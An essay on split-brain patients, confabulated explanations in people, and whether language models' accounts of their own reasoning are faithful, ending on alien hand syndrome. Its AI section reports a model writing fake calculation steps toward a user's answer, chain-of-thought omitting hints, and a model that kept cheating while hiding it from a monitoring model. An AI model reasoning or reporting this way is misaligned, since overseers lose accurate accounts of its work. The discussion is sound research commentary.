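Surgeons cut the corpus callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, recounts that the neurologist who examined the patients of the 1940s found very little wrong with them. One neurophysiologist joked that the only demonstrable function of the corpus callosum was to spread seizures. The surgeon had probably not cut the whole corpus callosum, and nobody had yet worked out how to test these patients.

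From the 1960s, researchers got clearer results by giving information to one hemisphere at a time. They can do this because the brain's connections to the eyes and hands are largely crossed. The right hemisphere receives what lies to the left of the point a person is looking at, and the left hemisphere receives what lies to the right. This is true of each eye, so covering one eye would not limit the information to one hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. In most patients, only the left hemisphere produces speech.

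*Visual integration across fixation* (Pinto, Villa and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of a patient known as DDC. He looked at a spot in the middle of a screen while shapes appeared to the side for 0.12 seconds, too briefly for him to look at them directly. The researchers tracked his gaze and discarded trials in which his eyes moved too far.

*New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) quotes the neuroscientist Michael Miller on what happens when a split-brain patient holds a comb with their eyes closed. The patient can name the comb when it is in their right hand. When it is in their left hand, they can't say what it is but will run it through their hair when asked to use it.

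### Joe's hat and the guessing game

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers from both sides of the debate, describes one of the most famous demonstrations. The word "Texas" appeared to the left of where a patient known as Joe was looking. His left hand drew a cowboy hat, but his comments showed no insight into why. To get from the word to a hat, his right hemisphere must have read it and linked it to something associated with Texas.

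Joe also played a version of "20 questions". The experimenters flashed a digit on his left, and he guessed it aloud. After a wrong guess, his left hand pointed up if the digit was higher or down if it was lower. He eventually said the right digit.

This looks like two agents talking to each other, one that knows the number and one that has to find it out. But de Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the number all along and had trouble saying it, like someone with a name on the tip of their tongue who can reject wrong suggestions and recognise the right one. Both accounts predict the same guesses and the same pointing, so we can't tell from the game which is correct.

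The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave an example, quoted in University of Notre Dame course material, that is harder to explain as a problem with speech. A patient sees "pencil" on the left and "toothbrush" on the right, then feels with both hands behind a screen for the matching object. The right hand picks up the pencil and discards it while the left hand is searching for it, and the left hand does the same with the toothbrush.

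### Evidence that the patient is still one agent

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients appear to be single agents. Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, notes that they can drive, hold down jobs and manage daily routines. They generally report feeling unchanged after the operation. This doesn't settle whether each patient is one agent, because in daily life patients can move their eyes and head until both hemispheres have seen the same things. Two agents with the same body, memories and surroundings might rarely have reason to disagree. De Haan and colleagues also say that nobody has systematically observed patients' everyday behaviour in much detail.

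Some laboratory results also suggest unity. Patients can report whether a flash appeared anywhere in view, and where it was, whether they answer with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. A patient who says he saw "nothing" on the left may therefore mean that he saw something but couldn't identify it. Patients can also judge whether two sloping lines on opposite sides would meet if extended, but most cannot tell whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same.

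Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) posed the main challenge to the two-agent view in *Split brain*. They gave a wide variety of tasks to two patients with complete cuts, and found that performance depended on which side the stimulus appeared on but not on how the patient responded. One patient, for example, was better at matching pictures to each other when they appeared on the left, and better at matching them to words when they appeared on the right, whether he answered aloud or with either hand. This conflicts with the classic account, in which a patient can respond to something on the left only with the left hand, and to something on the right only with the right hand or in words.

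The patients' confident answers were also equally accurate across types of response, and the researchers took confidence as a sign that the patients had consciously seen the stimulus. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver. However, neither patient could compare stimuli across the two sides, which is odd if a single perceiver has access to both.

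Pinto, Villa and colleagues asked DDC whether two shapes were the same and how sure he was. When both shapes were on one side, he did better than chance. When they were on opposite sides, he was guessing, but he felt highly confident on 52 per cent of trials, compared with 21 per cent when they were on one side. He even said the task was easier with the shapes around the centre. The researchers suggest that DDC still experiences one complete view but has lost the automatic process that joins its halves. They also mention the simpler possibility that the operation damaged his insight into his own performance.

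### How information might get across

A split-brain patient may still be two agents who exchange information, even if both hands and the voice can respond to both sides of the visual field. De Haan and colleagues discuss three ways the information could be exchanged, and these may work together.

Information may cross through deeper structures that the surgeon leaves intact. Myers (1984) found that patients who could not name complex pictures shown on the left could sometimes describe the pictures' category or context. This suggests that part of what the right hemisphere had recognised reached the left one. More recently, *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a brain-scanning study of split-brain patients, discussed evidence that some networks remain coordinated across the hemispheres after a complete cut, and attributed this to deeper connections.

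A hemisphere may also control the arm on its own side, at least for simple movements. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018), a reply to Pinto, cites an experiment with a patient called J.W., who saw the word "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. One hand had drawn what both hemispheres saw, but the drawing did not combine the two words into a new meaning.

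Finally, one hemisphere may pick up signals that the other produces through the body, such as a slight movement of the eyes or face, which is called cross-cueing. The patient L.B. could name digits from 2 to 9 shown on his left, but he took steadily longer for larger ones. He explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

Volz and colleagues think these mechanisms can explain Pinto's results without a single agent. A small eye movement could easily signal where a stimulus is, but signaling what it is would be much harder. They say this pattern appeared in one of the 2017 experiments, where the patient could report the location of a stimulus across hemispheres but not its identity. However, Pinto's team also reported that patients identified stimuli well above chance throughout the visual field, so signals about location cannot be the whole explanation.

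Pinto, Villa and colleagues object that cross-cueing probably carries no more than one bit of information, enough to choose between two options, and that most of the 2017 tasks required more. L.B.'s results are evidence against so low a limit, because he used counting to choose among eight digits, which takes three bits. A weak signal can convey more information if the patient has time to repeat it, so response times matter. Pinto's team found no significant delay when patients used the hand on the "wrong" side to show where a stimulus was. But according to Volz and colleagues, the team didn't report response times for the experiments with spoken answers, where a hemisphere's control of the arm on its own side could not explain the results.

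The second experiment with DDC has a similar weakness. He saw a square or a circle and then, after a pause, an "X" or a question mark that told him whether to report the shape. He could combine the two even when they appeared on opposite sides. But telling a square from a circle takes only one bit, which is within Pinto's own limit for cross-cueing, and the pause left time for cross-cueing to happen.

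Volz and colleagues also offer evidence for two separate streams of consciousness. In one study, split-brain patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, while healthy people were no faster. This is good evidence that the patients' two hemispheres can search in parallel, but it doesn't show that two agents are searching. As de Haan and colleagues note, many unconscious processes run independently and in parallel even in a healthy brain.

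### Three complete cuts and one that stopped short

New patients are rare because surgeons seldom perform the full operation now. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested four. Three (NR, TJ and LJ) had a completely cut corpus callosum. The surgeon had planned the same for BT but stopped because of a problem with an artery, leaving about a centimetre intact at the back. This part, the splenium, is thought to carry mainly visual information, so the researchers expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands.

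The researchers compared trials that one hemisphere could handle alone with trials that required both. In the finger task, the patient looked at the experimenter's nose and said how many fingers the experimenter held up on one side. In the touch task, the experimenter touched a finger on one of the patient's hands, and the patient indicated the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other. The patients also named objects by touch, copied patterns with coloured blocks, which the right hemisphere usually does better, and followed spoken requests to make hand gestures.

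| Task | Trial | Guessing gives | BT (partial cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers | Right side | 20% | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | – |
| Counting fingers | Left side | 20% | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | – |
| Same number on both sides? | Both sides | 50% | 9/10 | 4/10 | – | 2/4 |
| Locating a touch | Same hand | 20–25% | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Locating a touch | Other hand | 20–25% | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
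| Naming an object by touch | Right hand | 20% | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Naming an object by touch | Left hand | 20% | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |
| Copying block patterns | Left hand | Unclear | 8/8 | 8/8 | 5/6 | – |
| Copying block patterns | Right hand | Unclear | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/2 | – |
| Gestures on request | Right hand | Unclear | 6/6 | 6/6 | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Gestures on request | Left hand | Unclear | 6/6 | 5/6 | 4/12 | 0/3 |

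The touch task gives the clearest result. Together, the three patients with complete cuts located 36 of 38 touches on the same hand, but only 7 of 41 on the other hand, which is no better than guessing. BT made no mistakes in either condition and showed no sign of disconnection on any other task.

TJ was tested only once on naming objects by touch with her left hand because she insisted that she felt nothing there. Yet she could accurately show where someone had touched it, as long as she answered with that hand. She also used her left hand to copy all 9 gestures the experimenter showed her, but she made only 4 of 12 when the request was spoken.

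Other results are less clear because there were few trials. Bekir and colleagues count NR as unable to name objects in his left hand, but he named three of five, one fewer than BT. His score narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). The 20 per cent chance level assumes he was choosing among five known objects. If he didn't know which objects to expect, chance would be lower, and three correct answers would be stronger evidence that some information crossed between the hemispheres. NR also had no trouble with the blocks, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

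Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, report brain scans from the same group of patients. Only complete cuts widely disrupted coordination between the hemispheres. Coordination remained widespread in patients with partial cuts, even with only a centimetre of the splenium left. Miller told Fernandez that BT's brain looked fully synchronised and some signals between the front regions seemed to take an unusual route through the back.

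BT's brain probably took time to reorganise. He had his first tests almost six years after his operation, while some earlier patients with only the splenium left still had specific deficits within six months of theirs. But nobody tested BT soon after surgery, so he may never have had any deficits. The delay also makes it harder to compare him with the other three, who had their tests 6 to 34 months after surgery. Time alone is unlikely to explain BT's results, since DDC still could not compare shapes across the two sides many years after a complete cut.

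Bekir and colleagues say that their results contradict Pinto's claim that patients keep unified control of their responses. The touch results do contradict it, at least for these patients, because the same touch led to a correct response with one hand and a wrong one with the other. The finger task does not test the claim, because patients only answered aloud. To see whether the type of response mattered, the researchers would also have needed left-hand answers, which they recommend collecting in future studies. Pinto's patients had many more years to compensate for the cut, so both teams may be right about the patients they tested.

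### How many minds?

Philosophers have drawn at least four conclusions from these patients. The simplest is that each patient has two minds. The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* takes this view, on the grounds that each hemisphere can be conscious independently of the other. Two leading theories of consciousness seem to predict the same thing. According to de Haan and colleagues, integrated information theory implies that a system splits into separate conscious agents when much less information passes between its parts than within them. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. This theory also seems to imply a split, because each hemisphere has its own frontal regions that could make information available in this way.

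Bayne sets out an argument for divided consciousness before rejecting it. Suppose a patient sees "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. If she experienced both words together, she would have an experience of "key and ring", but nothing she says or does suggests that she has one. So, on this argument, her two experiences are not part of a single overall experience, unlike the taste of coffee and the sound of rain for someone drinking coffee by a window.

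But information often crosses between the two sides, which should not happen if there were two completely separate streams of consciousness. The patient N.G. could not match a pattern in her right hand with one on the left side of her view, but she could match a pattern in her left hand with one on the right. L.B. could name things on his left but could not compare them with things on his right, while N.G. could compare the two sides but could not name things on her left. This double dissociation means that naming and comparing must depend on at least partly different connections, and a single clean break would not produce it.

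Bayne proposes instead that the patient has one stream of consciousness, which switches between the hemispheres. On this view, the patient is conscious of "key" at one moment and "ring" at another, but never of both at once in separate streams. This fits patients' ordinary behaviour well, but is harder to reconcile with the visual search experiment, where both hemispheres seem to have worked at the same time. Bayne could reply that one of the searches was unconscious, but he also argues that the right hemisphere's abilities are too sophisticated to dismiss as unconscious.

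Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, suggested that there may be no whole number of minds that these patients have. Later philosophers have made this idea more precise. Michael Lockwood, for example, proposed that a patient's experiences of "key" and "ring" might each be joined to a third experience, such as a mood, without being joined to each other. Bayne finds this hard even to conceive of. He says that we can't imagine a bat's experience either, but we can at least make sense of the idea that a bat has one.

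That objection relies heavily on what seems conceivable to people whose brains are intact. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, argue that the processes behind consciousness are so complex that we should expect some cases to fall between one subject and two. If so, asking how many minds a split-brain patient has might be like asking how many clouds are in the sky when two are partly merged.

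Schechter argues that a split-brain patient is one person with two minds, and that each hemisphere supports its own perspective and its own intentional agent. Neither agent recognises the other as someone else, and each identifies with the whole human being. Schechter counts the patient as one person because she thinks being a person depends on this kind of self-consciousness and on how one deals with other people. Her view explains both the patient's conflicting responses in the laboratory and their ordinary social life outside it. It also requires us to accept that an agent can share a body with another for decades without noticing.

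### Different information or different aims?

Most of these theories are about experience, so they do not settle whether the patient has unity of agency. In *Consciousness after split-brain surgery* (2021), Schechter and Bayne distinguish unity of agency from unity of experience and say it is uncertain whether DDC has either.

Many of the famous demonstrations show divided information more clearly than divided aims. Joe was doing what the experimenter wanted both when his left hand drew a hat and when he honestly said he did not know why he had drawn it. Suppose the couple with the shared shopping basket each have half of the same list, and neither has seen the other's half. Each might remove something the other has added, but both would be trying to buy the same week's groceries.

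The search for the pencil and the toothbrush is stronger evidence of disunity. Each hand pursues a goal, rejecting objects until it finds the right one, without taking account of the other hand's target. No single aim seems to guide both hands during the search. However, the experimenter created this conflict by giving each hemisphere a different word. Some patients' hands also come into conflict without such instructions, especially soon after surgery.

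De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test. A patient would choose freely among four options and indicate each choice by imagining something, while a scanner read the answer from each hemisphere separately. If two agents chose independently and had no preferences among the options, they would agree about a quarter of the time. Frequent disagreement would be hard to reconcile with a single decision-maker, but consistent agreement would not prove there was only one, because two agents with similar brains might have similar preferences or pass signals to each other.

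Existing results show that unity comes in degrees. Bekir and colleagues measure disconnection by subtracting the proportion of correct answers on trials that need both hemispheres from the proportion on trials that need only one. A score of 0 means no disconnection, and 1 means complete disconnection. On the touch task, the scores are 0 for BT, 0.5 for NR, 0.75 for LJ and 0.87 for TJ. The same person can also be more divided on one task than another, as N.G. and L.B. were. Unity can also change over time. *The emergence of the capacity to name left visual field stimuli* (Baynes, Wessinger and colleagues, 1995) reports that J.W. had become able to name things on his left, which he had not done in earlier tests.

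Unity depends on connections, but not in proportion to their number. The corpus callosum has about 250 million fibres, and BT, who has only a small fraction of them, does as well as a healthy person on these tests. Unity seems to depend on whether information can reach the processes that use it, by whatever route, before the person has to act. Some of those routes may run outside the brain. The philosopher Adrian Downey argues that patients make up for the missing fibres by passing information through their bodies and surroundings. A patient does something like this when she turns her head so that both hemispheres receive visual input from the same cup.

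None of this supports the weak claim, because those who count two agents and those who count one all believe that an agent controls the patient's speech. They disagree about whether the same agent also controls the left hand. But the patients do show that fluent, sincere speech may not represent the whole system. When TJ said she felt nothing in her left hand, she was reporting all that was available to her speech, yet that hand could still show exactly where someone had touched it.

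## Invented reasons: the left-hemisphere interpreter and models' accounts of themselves

Some split-brain patients have given fluent but false reasons for what their left hand did, whereas TJ only denied feeling anything in hers. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga attributes these reasons to the interpreter, his name for a left-hemisphere process that explains actions without access to their causes. Language models also give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer, and writers on AI often compare the two, mainly as cases of self-attribution.

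### The shovel and the chicken shed

The best-known example comes from an experiment that Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux ran in the late 1970s with a teenager called P.S. They flashed two pictures at the same moment, a chicken's claw to the right of the spot he was looking at and a snow scene to the left, so his left hemisphere received only the claw and his right hemisphere only the snow scene. He then pointed to matching pictures in a set that both hemispheres could see. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, so each hand correctly matched the picture received by the hemisphere that controls it.

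The researchers then asked him why he had chosen them. Gazzaniga's *Scientific American* article *Spheres of Influence* reports P.S.'s answer that the claw went with the chicken, "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". He was right about the chicken but wrong about the shovel, which his left hand had chosen to go with the snow. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, could see the hand pointing at a shovel but had no information about the snow. The chicken shed was a reasonable guess, but he stated it as fact.

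Researchers have also flashed written commands to the right hemisphere. In Macmillan's textbook chapter *Our Divided Brain*, the command is "Walk", and the patient explains that he is going into the house to get a Coke. *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism* (Marinsek and Gazzaniga, 2016) describes a patient who was given the command to stand up and said he was thirsty. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a patient who stood up on command and said he needed to stretch. Another patient laughed on command and told the researchers that they were funny.

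These may be separate occasions, or one story may have changed as people retold it. Either way, each is a single memorable answer, and we would need to know how often patients admitted they had no idea. Gazzaniga's article claims that the left hemisphere will not say "I don't know". But when Joe's left hand drew a cowboy hat, he said he didn't know why he had drawn it.

Pinto and colleagues point out that split-brain patients can detect things anywhere in view, so P.S. may also have been able to say that there had been a second picture he couldn't identify, but he told the story about the shed instead.

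### Very few patients, and an unusual one

According to Gazzaniga's article, researchers have thoroughly tested only ten split-brain patients. Even fewer can take part in the command experiments, because the right hemisphere must understand a written word to act on it. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), Gazzaniga wrote that most people's right hemispheres have almost no language, and that the first three patients he studied had led him to think otherwise.

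P.S. had more language in his right hemisphere than any earlier patient. His seizures began in the left side of his brain when he was about two, which may have led the right side to take on some language functions. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) describe using a slide projector to flash words to one hemisphere at a time. His right hemisphere could not produce speech, but he could answer questions put to it by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand.

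When the researchers used this method to ask what job he would choose, he spelled out "automobile race", although he regularly said aloud that he wanted to be a draftsman. In another test he rated words from good to bad, and he consistently rated those shown to the right hemisphere more negatively. On a similar test about a month later, he gave the same rating for both hemispheres on 12 of 16 words.

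So P.S.'s false reason for choosing the shovel shows only that his speech lacked the relevant information. Whatever guided his left hand had that information, and he might have been able to spell out "snow" with Scrabble letters. LeDoux and colleagues warned that P.S. showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does.

P.S. also changed over the years. *Interhemispheric Integration* (Gazzaniga, 1988) reports that he had become able to pass the name of anything he could name from one hemisphere to the other, although "rows" might arrive as "rose". A scan of another well-known patient, V.P., showed that her surgeon had missed some fibres. In later work with either patient, researchers could not assume that the speaking hemisphere had no information about what was shown to the other.

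### Does everyone have an interpreter?

Gazzaniga claims more broadly that the same process runs in everyone. Roser and Gazzaniga argue in *Automatic Brains—Interpretive Minds* (2004) that it continually ties our perceptions, memories and actions into a personal story, and that this may be why we feel like a single self. In a healthy brain the interpreter has good information, so its mistakes are hard to see. Surgery or injury exposes the interpreter by cutting off some of that information.

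Some of the evidence for the left-hemisphere interpreter comes from a guessing game. A light appears at the top of a screen on 80 per cent of trials and at the bottom on the rest, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" is right 80 per cent of the time. Most people instead look for a pattern and guess "top" about 80 per cent of the time, so they are right only about 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). When researchers tested the hemispheres of split-brain patients separately, the left hemisphere guessed as most people do, while the right nearly always guessed the more frequent position. Gazzaniga concludes that the left hemisphere searches for explanations even where there are none.

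A later version of the game, however, used faces, which the right hemisphere handles better. This time the right hemisphere's guesses matched the frequencies and the left's were random. The search for patterns may therefore come from whichever hemisphere is better at the material, rather than from an interpreter that is always on the left.

Studies of healthy people are better evidence that invented reasons are common, though they don't show where in the brain the reasons come from. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left, so position clearly affected the choice. None of the shoppers mentioned position, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have made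 a difference.

In an experiment described in Chater's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face they preferred. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason. On a few trials they used sleight of hand to give people the face they had rejected. People noticed about 13 per cent of these switches at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even if we include those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. In the other cases they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some praised earrings that the person they had chosen was not wearing. The researchers call this choice blindness.

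Chater, a psychologist, concludes that we have no stable beliefs or desires to report, and that we make up our reasons when someone asks for them. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Someone who praises the earrings may like earrings, and may have chosen the first face for another reason, such as liking its smile. The praise is wrong as an explanation of the earlier choice, but it may accurately describe what the person likes about the photograph they are now holding.

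According to a reader's comment on Chater's article, Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with an interviewer who guided people back to the moment of choosing before they saw the switched photograph, and these people detected 80 per cent of switches. This suggests that people can know more about their choices than they show under ordinary conditions. However, going back over the choice may only have strengthened their memory of the face, which would help them notice a switch even if they did not know why they had preferred it. The commenter also points out that Nisbett and Wilson doubted only people's knowledge of why they act, not of what they are thinking or feeling.

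### How a model says it adds

Researchers can sometimes compare a language model's explanation with the computation it is meant to describe. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy, also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. Two processes ran in parallel. One approximated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95.

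When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The answer was right, but the model had not used that method. It probably gave this explanation because its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the one and none of how this model adds. The model had learned to add and, separately, to explain addition the way people usually do.

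This resembles the chicken shed example quite closely, since both explanations draw on what is generally plausible rather than on what happened. The mistake is also an ordinary one. A fluent English speaker who says "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus" follows a rule about adjective order, but if asked why, may invent a rule or say that it sounds better.

Another example in the same study is more worrying. The researchers gave the model a problem involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not calculate, along with an answer the user had supposedly worked out by hand. The model wrote out steps leading to that answer. When the researchers examined the model's internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it. The written steps presented this value as the result of a calculation.

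### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Faithfulness matters because developers hope that reading a model's chain of thought will let them catch it planning something harmful.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, used hints to test whether models' chains of thought are faithful. They asked a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changed its answer to C, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek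 R1 in 39 per cent.

Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, puts the figure well below 20 per cent, which is true of many combinations of model and hint but not of these averages, though they are still low. Rewarding the models for correct answers improved faithfulness at first, but the improvement soon stopped. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a chain of thought can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out.

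Written reasoning may still affect a model's answer even if it rarely mentions hints. Researchers test this by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes or reworded the text, and found that models varied widely in how much their answers depended on it, with larger models tending to depend on it less. Tutek and colleagues (2025) instead edited a model's weights to remove what it had learned about a particular reasoning step. This changed the answer for some steps but not for others.

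A 2026 study by Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, *By-passing the rationale*, helps to explain the variation. Šekrst reports that it found answers often did not depend on the models' written reasoning, even when that reasoning was long and plausible. Answers depended on it more when problems needed more computation and when models had been trained specifically to reason. Without that training, even larger models tended to bypass what they wrote.

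This makes sense if we think of written reasoning as working space. Most people can add 36 and 59 in their heads, so anything they write down afterwards may be a tidy reconstruction. But few people can multiply two six-digit numbers without paper, so if they get the right answer by writing out the steps, those steps are a good record of how they did it. Šekrst's suggestion that stronger models solve problems internally and then write a sort of press release fits easy problems much better than hard ones.

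Developers can also make a model's stated reasoning less faithful when they try to improve it. Baker and colleagues (2025) used a second model to check the chain of thought of a model being trained for signs of cheating. When they penalised the model being trained too heavily for these signs, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. No such pressure shaped P.S.'s explanation of the shovel. A model's account of its reasons can be wrong because the model has no better information, because training has rewarded explanations that people like, or both.

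### Can a model detect its own states?

If models could never report anything about their internal activity, their explanations of themselves would all be guesses. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether they can, using a method called concept injection. He found the pattern of activity for a concept inside a model, then added that pattern to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation. He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

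Claude Opus 4.1, the most successful model, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain this, because there were so many possible concepts. The model also sometimes reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so in those cases it could not have inferred the concept from its own text.

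Lindsey also ran trials without any injection. In 100 of these, the models that Anthropic had released to the public never claimed to detect a thought. This result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is still far below 20 per cent. False alarms were much more common in models without the usual assistant training. Šekrst stresses that models have confidently reported concepts that nobody injected, and that Lindsey himself says conversation alone cannot separate real introspection from confabulation. The injections were therefore necessary, because the researcher has to know what is in the model before checking what it reports.

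Binder and colleagues tested this without interfering with a model's activity. They found that a model could predict its own behaviour in a hypothetical situation better than a stronger model could predict it, even when the stronger model had trained on examples of that behaviour. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

Neither result shows that models can usually identify why they give an answer. Opus 4.1 missed about four out of five injected concepts even when researchers told it what to look for. An injected concept is also an unusual disturbance, and a model that can detect one may still be unable to identify the causes of its ordinary answers. But the results do rule out the view that everything a model writes about its internal states must be invented.

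### Would an honest narrator stop being conscious?

Most AI researchers treat an unfaithful chain of thought as a fault to correct. Šekrst, a philosopher at the University of Zagreb, argues that correcting it would also remove something that certain theories of consciousness require.

These theories draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who set out his multiple-drafts model in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). On this view, the brain simultaneously produces many partial accounts of what is going on, and no inner observer reads them and picks the final version. Conscious thought is whichever account gains the most influence. Dennett calls the self a centre of narrative gravity. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle, but it is still useful for predicting how the ring will move. Dennett similarly thinks the self is the main character in the stories that a brain produces,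 not a part of the brain that tells them.

Šekrst takes from Dennett and Gazzaniga the idea that conscious self-experience is partly a story told without clear access to the processes it describes. A language model has something similar, because the account in its chain of thought may not match the internal activity that produces its answer. Safety researchers want the two to match reliably, and Šekrst argues that the only way to guarantee this is to generate the account from the activity itself. The model's account would then be based on access that these theories say conscious self-narration lacks.

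Šekrst's argument is conditional. It does not claim that models are conscious or that narrative theories are true, and Šekrst thinks safety should take priority in any case. Šekrst asks developers to record when their training changes how a model describes itself, so that anyone who later looks for signs of consciousness knows what they are measuring.

Šekrst considers the objection that a model's account of itself can be accurate without any special access. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates a representation of Texas on the way to "Austin". If it then explained its answer by writing that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin, the explanation would be accurate, even though nothing in the model had inspected the Texas representation to write it. Šekrst replies that safety researchers could not rely on such a match, because it might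 disappear once the model had an incentive to hide something.

That reply leaves out cases where the model uses its chain of thought as working space. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing down its steps, the chain of thought is faithful because the model uses it to reach the answer. The match between the written steps and the model's reasoning is then more than a coincidence, but the model doesn't need to inspect its own activity to produce it, just as someone doing long multiplication on paper doesn't need to observe their own neurons.

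Šekrst argues that introspection doesn't offer another way out, whether or not it is reliable. If a model's introspection stays as unreliable as it is now, safety researchers can't trust it, and the model remains a confabulating narrator. If it becomes reliable, the model's reports are measurements and no longer a narrative in the sense these theories require.

The dilemma depends on treating access to one's reasons and access to the machinery behind them as the same thing. The man who opens a window because the room is stuffy, and says so, gives the right reason. It would be strange for a theory of consciousness to count this against him. Šekrst could reply that the man still knows nothing about the brain activity that moved his arm. But then a model could also give its real reasons, including the hint it followed, without access to its underlying machinery. This would be enough for many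 safety purposes, since someone checking an answer wants to know about the hint, not every multiplication inside the model.

Šekrst comes close to accepting this when discussing whether a system with a perfect record of its own workings could be conscious. One reply is that anyone who thinks it could has already rejected narrative theories, and that under some other theories of consciousness, accuracy would count in favour of the system being conscious. The other is that no finite system could keep such a record, because a complete report would also have to describe the process of making the report, and then the process of describing that. Every real account must therefore be selective and compressed. If so, even a very faithful chain of thought would remain partial, which is much of what narrative theories require. The two aims may be in some tension, but Šekrst has not shown that they are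 incompatible.

### False reasons and real aims

Šekrst calls the hint experiments structurally analogous to the split-brain cases, but the hint stays in the model's context window while the model writes its reasoning, whereas the snow scene never reached the hemisphere that explained the shovel. A closer human parallel is the shopper with the stockings, who could see which pair was on the right but did not recognise that its position had affected the choice. The arithmetic example is more like the chicken shed, because the model's context contains the sum and the answer but no record of the two processes that connected them.

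All of these people had aims, and their wrong explanations give us no reason to doubt that. P.S. was trying to match pictures, as the researchers had asked, and he did so correctly with both hands. The shoppers wanted good stockings. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's story about carrying the one is evidence that it describes its arithmetic badly, but not evidence for or against its pursuing goals. In the cosine problem, the model gave a false explanation while doing something that looks slightly like pursuing a goal, since it chose its steps to lead to a particular answer.

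A fluent explanation is also poor evidence that a single set of aims lies behind an action. Marinsek and Gazzaniga describe a test in which L.B. gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to pictures that only his right hemisphere had seen. After three thumbs-down in a row, an experimenter questioned the last one. "Guess I'm antisocial," L.B. replied. He spoke as if one person with one attitude had judged the pictures, although the hemisphere that produced the remark had not seen them. A model that writes "I chose this because" also uses the first person singular, and would do so whether one process or several had produced its answer.

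## Alien and anarchic hands: purposeful movements the patient did not will

P.S. explained the shovel as if he had chosen it himself. People with an anarchic hand, by contrast, see their own hand reach for something, grip it or push it away, apparently on purpose, and say that they did not mean to do it. They are usually right, so their speech is a better guide to what they want than their hand's movements are.

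### Three forms and two names

In 1908, Kurt Goldstein described a 57-year-old woman whose left hand acted on its own and once grabbed her by the throat. *Unraveling the mystery of alien hand syndrome* (Moghib, Shivashankar and colleagues, 2025) recounts her case and reviews 72 recent ones, which it divides into frontal, callosal and posterior forms.

The frontal form usually affects the dominant hand, which grasps and uses objects against the person's will. A stroke damaged the front of a 54-year-old woman's corpus callosum and the cortex near the midline of her brain. Afterward, her right hand groped continuously and kept hold of things. She tried to control it by clamping it under her thigh.

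In the callosal form, one hand interferes with the other. After a burst aneurysm damaged most of his corpus callosum, a 37-year-old man's left hand undid what his right hand had done. He and his family described a "thief hand" that took back a plate or money the right hand had just put down. He sometimes wrestled with the left hand or sat on it.

The posterior form follows damage to the parietal or occipital lobes or the thalamus. The arm may float upwards or move aimlessly, and it may feel strange to the patient. A 78-year-old woman with this form said her left arm and hand had "a will of their own" and called the arm "annoying", but she never denied that it was hers. The movements stopped for a few seconds when someone guided her attention to the left.

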